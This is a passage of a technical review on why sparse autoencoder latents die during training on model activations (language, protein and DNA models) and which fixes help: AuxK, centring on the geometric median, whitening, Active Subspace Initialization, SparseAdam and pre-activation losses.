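|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini embeddings, $k = 64$ | 9,216 | 2,713 (29.4%) | 9,216 | 38 (0.4%) |
| Gemini embeddings, $k = 128$ | 9,216 | 1,296 (14.1%) | 9,216 | 184 (2.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 16,384 | 82.8% | 65,536 | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | 54–69%, depending on layer | 9,216 | about 0% |

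The Gemini results are averages over three random seeds. At $k = 64$, the drop in dead latents with AuxK is far larger than the variation between seeds, although the 95% interval for the final count is wide, at 38 ± 116. Raising $k$ to 256 without AuxK also helped, leaving only 374 latents dead. AuxK improved only the count, since retrieval quality stayed about the same or got worse.

The Qwen comparison is less controlled because the SAEs with AuxK were four times as wide. The extra width probably works against AuxK, since Naihin and Stambler found that in layer 27 runs without AuxK, tripling the number of latents at the same $k$ raised the dead share from 77.4% to 89.4%. The layer 18 result with AuxK also held after only 50 million training tokens, the same number used in the run without AuxK. For Gemma-2-2B, the runs with and without AuxK match in both width and number of training tokens.

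Without AuxK, many latents were dead at other layers of Qwen3-8B besides layer 18, with 61.0% dead at layer 9 and 78.3% at layer 27. Rare firing is a poor explanation for such high figures in SAEs this narrow. With 16,384 latents and 80 active per token, the average latent should fire almost 10,000 times in 2 million tokens.

These SAEs also started with the encoder as a scaled transpose of the decoder, so tied initialization alone was not enough to keep most latents alive on Qwen3-8B, though it clearly helped on GPT-2 small. The short training runs may partly explain this, because they left dead latents little time to recover indirectly.

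AuxK was not always enough to keep latents alive either. Naihin and Stambler also trained a 65,536-latent SAE on layer 18 with ordinary per-token TopK and AuxK. After 50 million tokens, 91.7% of its latents were dead, compared with 0.0% for BatchTopK at the same width, average sparsity and training length.

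## Finding out why latents still die, and what to change

AuxK can fail even when the recipe is followed faithfully, often because of the activations the SAE is trained on. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the same configuration on language, vision, protein and DNA models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. On models like AlphaFold3, most latents were dead before the first training step.

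### A large average activation

Some dimensions of AlphaFold3's activations have large, nearly constant values on every token, so the mean activation $\mu$ is long compared with the variation around it. If the biases start at zero, the pre-activation of a latent with encoder row $w$ splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The part $w \cdot \mu$ is the same for every input. If it is very negative, the latent stays below zero on every input, and if it is very positive, the latent always fires. Simon and colleagues measure how large the mean is relative to the variation with $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension.

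For random unit rows in $d$ dimensions, $w \cdot \mu$ is roughly normal across latents, with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. The varying part has a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$ across inputs. Over $N$ inputs its largest value is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A latent is dead-by-ReLU if $w \cdot \mu$ lies further below zero than that. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ cancels, which leaves

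$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With TopK and a large $\gamma$, nearly the same $k$ of the $n$ latents win on every input, so the threshold for firing is almost fixed and

$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

This second probability covers every latent that never fires, including the dead-by-ReLU ones.

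If $\gamma = 15$, about the value for AlphaFold3, with $k = 64$, $n = 8{,}192$ and 100,000 inputs, then $C = 4.26$, $C/\gamma = 0.284$ and $t_k = 2.42$. About 39% of latents are never positive and about 98% never reach the top 64, so only roughly 130 ever fire. With 10 million inputs, $C$ rises only to 5.2 and the shares barely change, to 36% and 98%. With $\gamma = 1$ and 100,000 inputs, only one latent in 100,000 is never positive.

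Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the dead-by-ReLU share at initialization and 0.89 with the dead-by-TopK share. When Simon and colleagues generated synthetic activations with a chosen $\gamma$, the dead share rose steadily with $\gamma$, so the link is very likely causal. The first formula predicts somewhat too many deaths when activations have heavy tails, because rare extreme inputs keep some latents alive.

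### Why AuxK can't replace centring

In synthetic runs with $\gamma = 20$, training revived dead-by-TopK latents within about 200,000 steps. Latents aligned with $\mu$ first learn to reconstruct it, and their activations then shrink, which lowers the threshold for reaching the top $k$. Dead-by-ReLU latents revived only as the shared bias changed, and none revived when Simon and colleagues froze it.

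The bias learns slowly because encoder gradients grow with the size of the input, while the bias gradient does not. The live latents therefore capture $\mu$ first and remove most of the error that would have moved the bias. The bias covered about 99% of the distance to $\mu$ within 200,000 steps at $\gamma \leq 5$, but only 50–70% after 2 million steps at $\gamma \geq 30$.

The shrinking activations also kill latents, since some pre-activations fall below zero on every input. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths cancelled half of the revivals. AuxK prevented most of these deaths by giving dead-by-TopK latents a gradient that helped keep their pre-activations positive. But at $\gamma \geq 30$, most dead-by-ReLU latents start with negative pre-activations on every input, so AuxK gives them no direct gradient.

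AuxK could in principle help these latents indirectly. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) points out that the AuxK gradient also reaches $b_{pre}$, which affects every latent's pre-activation. But in the synthetic runs, $b_{pre}$ approached $\mu$ at about the same speed with and without AuxK.

Starting $b_{pre}$ at the centre of the data removes the $w \cdot \mu$ term before training begins. Simon and colleagues tested this on a middle layer of ESM3, a protein language model, where $\gamma$ is about 8. By the end of training, about 75% of latents were dead in the baseline, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centring. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents also had good matches for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents.

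Gao et al. already centre the data by starting $b_{pre}$ at the geometric median. A reimplementation that starts it at zero lacks this centring, and at high $\gamma$ AuxK can't compensate. Gao et al. also subtract from each vector the average of its own entries, but this can't replace the centring because it doesn't remove a mean that differs between dimensions.

The choice of centre also affects how many latents are dead. On 15 of the 19 models that Simon and colleagues studied, the ordinary mean and the geometric median were nearly equal. On the other four, a few tokens with extremely large activations distorted the ordinary mean. In one layer of ModernBERT-Large, a text encoder, 34.5% of latents were dead at initialization without centring. Centring on the ordinary mean raised this to 88.3%, while centring on the geometric median reduced it to zero.

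Centring does not always prevent dead latents. Naihin and Stambler started their Qwen3-8B SAEs from the geometric median and still found many dead latents without AuxK. They attribute this to differences in the length of the activation vectors. A longer vector increases the size of every pre-activation, so under BatchTopK the longest vectors account for a disproportionate share of the activations kept in each batch, and latents that respond to other content get little gradient. Gao and colleagues remove these differences by scaling every input to length one, so a reimplementation should keep that step too.

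### Variation in too few directions

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, link dead latents to activations that vary mostly within a small subspace. They measure this with the effective rank. If $s_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the centred activations, which is proportional to their spread along the $i$-th principal direction, then

$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

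The effective rank equals the number of dimensions if the spread is the same in all of them, and approaches 1 if one direction dominates. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank of attention outputs is about 60% of the full dimension, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. More latents die where the effective rank is lower. With 32,768 latents and $k = 64$, 76% were dead on the attention output of layer 7, compared with 0.06% on the residual stream at the same layer.

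Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, modifies the tied start:

1. Centre a sample of activations and find its principal directions.
2. Keep the top 768 of the 4,096 directions.
3. Project each random decoder column onto the space that these directions span.
4. Set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder.

Latents then start in directions where the data varies. Any number of directions between 256 and 2,048 worked about equally well. But the method helped little when training began with many active latents and gradually reduced the number, because latents drifted out of the subspace early in training. It may therefore work poorly with schedules like the one Zhuo and colleagues used for their transcoder.

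At 1 million latents, 87% of the latents in an ordinary TopK SAE on Llama's attention outputs were dead. The new initialization still left many dead at this size, but adding SparseAdam, a variant of Adam, brought the share below 1%.

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When a latent hasn't fired for a long time, both averages are near zero. With the decay rates that Wang and colleagues used, a single new gradient $g$ sets them to $0.1g$ and $0.001g^2$, so the first update is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$ times the learning rate. The gradient average then fades over many steps and keeps moving the weights while the latent is silent, for a total shift of about 30 times the learning rate. One firing can therefore move a latent's weights far enough to silence it again. SparseAdam updates the weights and averages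 only when the latent has a gradient, so the weights don't keep moving after the latent stops firing.

Wang and colleagues leave open whether low rank causes the deaths. Simon and colleagues offer a mechanism by which it could. A latent with encoder weights $w$ has pre-activation variance $w^\top \Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. If a few directions carry nearly all the variance, the latents aligned with them have the largest pre-activations on almost every input, and the others never reach the top $k$.

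They found an extreme case in Evo1, a DNA language model, where 4 of 4,096 principal directions carry 99% of the variance. Centring the data reduced the share of latents that were dead at initialization only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. PCA whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every principal direction, left no latents dead at initialization. With partial rescaling, fewer latents were dead the more equal the variances became. This is good evidence that unequal variance causes dead latents, at least in extreme cases.

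Active Subspace Initialization worked less well on Evo1. A subspace of 768 directions still contains the few dominant ones, so the same latents keep being selected. The share of dead latents was low only when the subspace had one or two directions, which means the whole dictionary starts on a line or a plane. Whitening also has a drawback, because it makes errors in low-variance directions count as much as errors in high-variance ones. Simon and colleagues cite earlier work in which whitening improved latents on SAEBench, but they warn that the high-variance directions may hold more of the structure worth finding.

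It is less clear how many of the dead latents on Llama's attention outputs are due to low rank. Wang and colleagues started both biases at zero, so a large mean $\mu$ could have caused some of the deaths in their baselines. Their initialization may correct part of this offset, because it projects the encoder rows onto the active subspace, and any part of $\mu$ outside that subspace then has no effect on the pre-activations. Neither paper tests centring alone on these activations.

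### What the revived latents are worth

An SAE with fewer dead latents is not necessarily better. The table shows results from Wang and colleagues for SAEs with 32,768 latents on three attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the number of dead latents, followed by the normalized MSE.

| Layer | TopK alone | With AuxK | With Active Subspace Initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25,836; 0.329 | 98; 0.298 | 5,308; 0.289 |
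| 15 | 16,144; 0.334 | 55; 0.322 | 4; 0.317 |
| 23 | 15,542; 0.213 | 332; 0.202 | 27; 0.201 |

In layer 7, AuxK left far fewer dead latents than the new initialization but had higher error. The same happened at the largest widths in layer 15, where Wang and colleagues scaled up to 1 million latents. They conclude that the latents AuxK revives "contribute little to actual reconstruction quality".

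Adding AuxK to TopK reduced the error a little, by about 9% in layer 7 and 3% in layer 15, and brought roughly 26,000 and 16,000 latents back into use, respectively. The benefit shrank as $k$ grew. In layer 15 with $k = 70$, AuxK revived almost 9,000 latents but lowered the error by less than 1%.

Reconstruction error is weak evidence of whether a latent represents a recognizable concept. Wang and colleagues had raters score 50 latents from an ordinary TopK SAE and 50 from one with the new initialization, without knowing which was which. The raters found a clear pattern in 30 latents from the ordinary SAE and 31 from the other, but they scored no latents from an SAE trained with AuxK.

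Naihin and Stambler warn more directly that AuxK can keep every latent alive while many of them mostly detect the activation vector's length. They trained two SAEs on Qwen3-8B, both with AuxK. The standard one had no dead latents. The other's encoder scores each latent mainly by the angle between its encoder row and the input, with much less weight on the input's length. The two had about the same reconstruction error, but on eight text classification tasks, the best single latent reached an average accuracy of 67% in the standard SAE and 81% in the other. Latents that appeared only in the standard SAE fired 22 times as often on the longest quarter of activation vectors as on the shortest.

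### Repairs for negative and rarely active latents

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* uses a leaky rectifier that multiplies negative pre-activations by 0.01, so that AuxK can also train latents whose pre-activations are negative. Raw negative values had made the auxiliary reconstruction 7 to 14 times as large as the error it was meant to match. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, outputs about 0.69 for every latent whose pre-activation is near zero, and these small outputs add up across a large dictionary.

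There is little evidence for the leaky version. A synthetic check confirmed that negative latents receive a gradient, but did not show that they come back to life. The gradient can raise or lower a pre-activation, and raises it only if that improves the match to the error. AuxK selects negative latents only when too few positive ones are available.

Anthropic's method pushes inactive latents upward more directly. In January 2025 Anthropic described a "pre-act loss" for JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and outputs zero below it. In terms of the pre-activation $a_i$, the loss is

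$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - a_i)\,\|v_i\|_2, \qquad \lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}.$$

This loss raises the pre-activation of every inactive latent, however negative it is. The coefficient is tiny because the loss applies to nearly all latents on every input. The published formula uses the latent's output instead of the pre-activation $a_i$, but Anthropic probably intended the pre-activation, because the output is constant below the threshold and would pass no gradient to the encoder.

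Anthropic also sets each latent's encoder bias so that about 10,000 latents fire per input at the start. This bias offsets each latent's $w \cdot \mu$, which has much of the same effect as centring. The team found the loss "extremely helpful" against dead latents and considered the bias important, but had not tested every choice separately.

Some latents that count as dead do fire, but too rarely to be useful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, trained SAEs on synthetic data with 16,384 known features. At an L0 of 15, BatchTopK SAEs had more dead latents than at higher L0, even with AuxK. A latent counted as dead if it didn't fire in a window of one million samples, and many of these latents still fired occasionally, but much less than once per million. The rarest true features were designed to appear about 500 times in a million samples, so these latents were not just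 tracking rare features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled into a poor solution.

The problem was worse in Matryoshka SAEs, which train each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own. Dead latents in the smallest part need to learn from that part's large error, but ordinary AuxK trains them on the much smaller error of the full SAE. Computing a separate auxiliary loss for each part reduced the number of dead latents, especially at low L0.

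Low $k$ also slows recovery on real data. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that SAEs with smaller $k$ took much longer to lose their dead latents under AuxK, and that some never lost all of them. If many latents are dead at low $k$, it may therefore be worth training longer or raising $k$ before changing the loss.

### What to check, in order

The best first step is to count dead latents at initialization, which takes about 100,000 tokens and no training. The count should separate latents that are never positive from those that are sometimes positive but never reach the top $k$.

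1. **Centring.** Check that $b_{pre}$ starts at the geometric median of the same activations that the SAE receives, after any rescaling. Many never-positive latents suggest that it does not. When measuring $\gamma$, normalize each token first, because large differences in length between tokens can hide the offset.
2. **Effective rank.** If many latents still never reach the top $k$ after centring, measure the effective rank. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening below about 2% of the full dimension, using variances in place of the singular values above, which gives lower numbers than Wang and colleagues' formula. The cutoff is rough. Of the eight layers they list below it, five had more than 20% dead latents after centring, but three had under 3%. For milder cases, Active Subspace Initialization leaves the data and the loss unchanged.
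3. **Learning rate.** If latents are alive at the start and die during training, try a lower learning rate, then SparseAdam. Centring should come first because it makes the choice less delicate. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, it kept the dead share below 6% across a hundredfold range of learning rates.
4. **AuxK settings.** Adjust the dead-latent window, $k_{aux}$ and $\alpha$ last. Wang and colleagues tried $k_{aux}$ from 256 to 2,048 and settled on 512, and they found $\alpha$ less important. Compare reconstruction error as well as the dead count, since AuxK can improve the count much more than the error.
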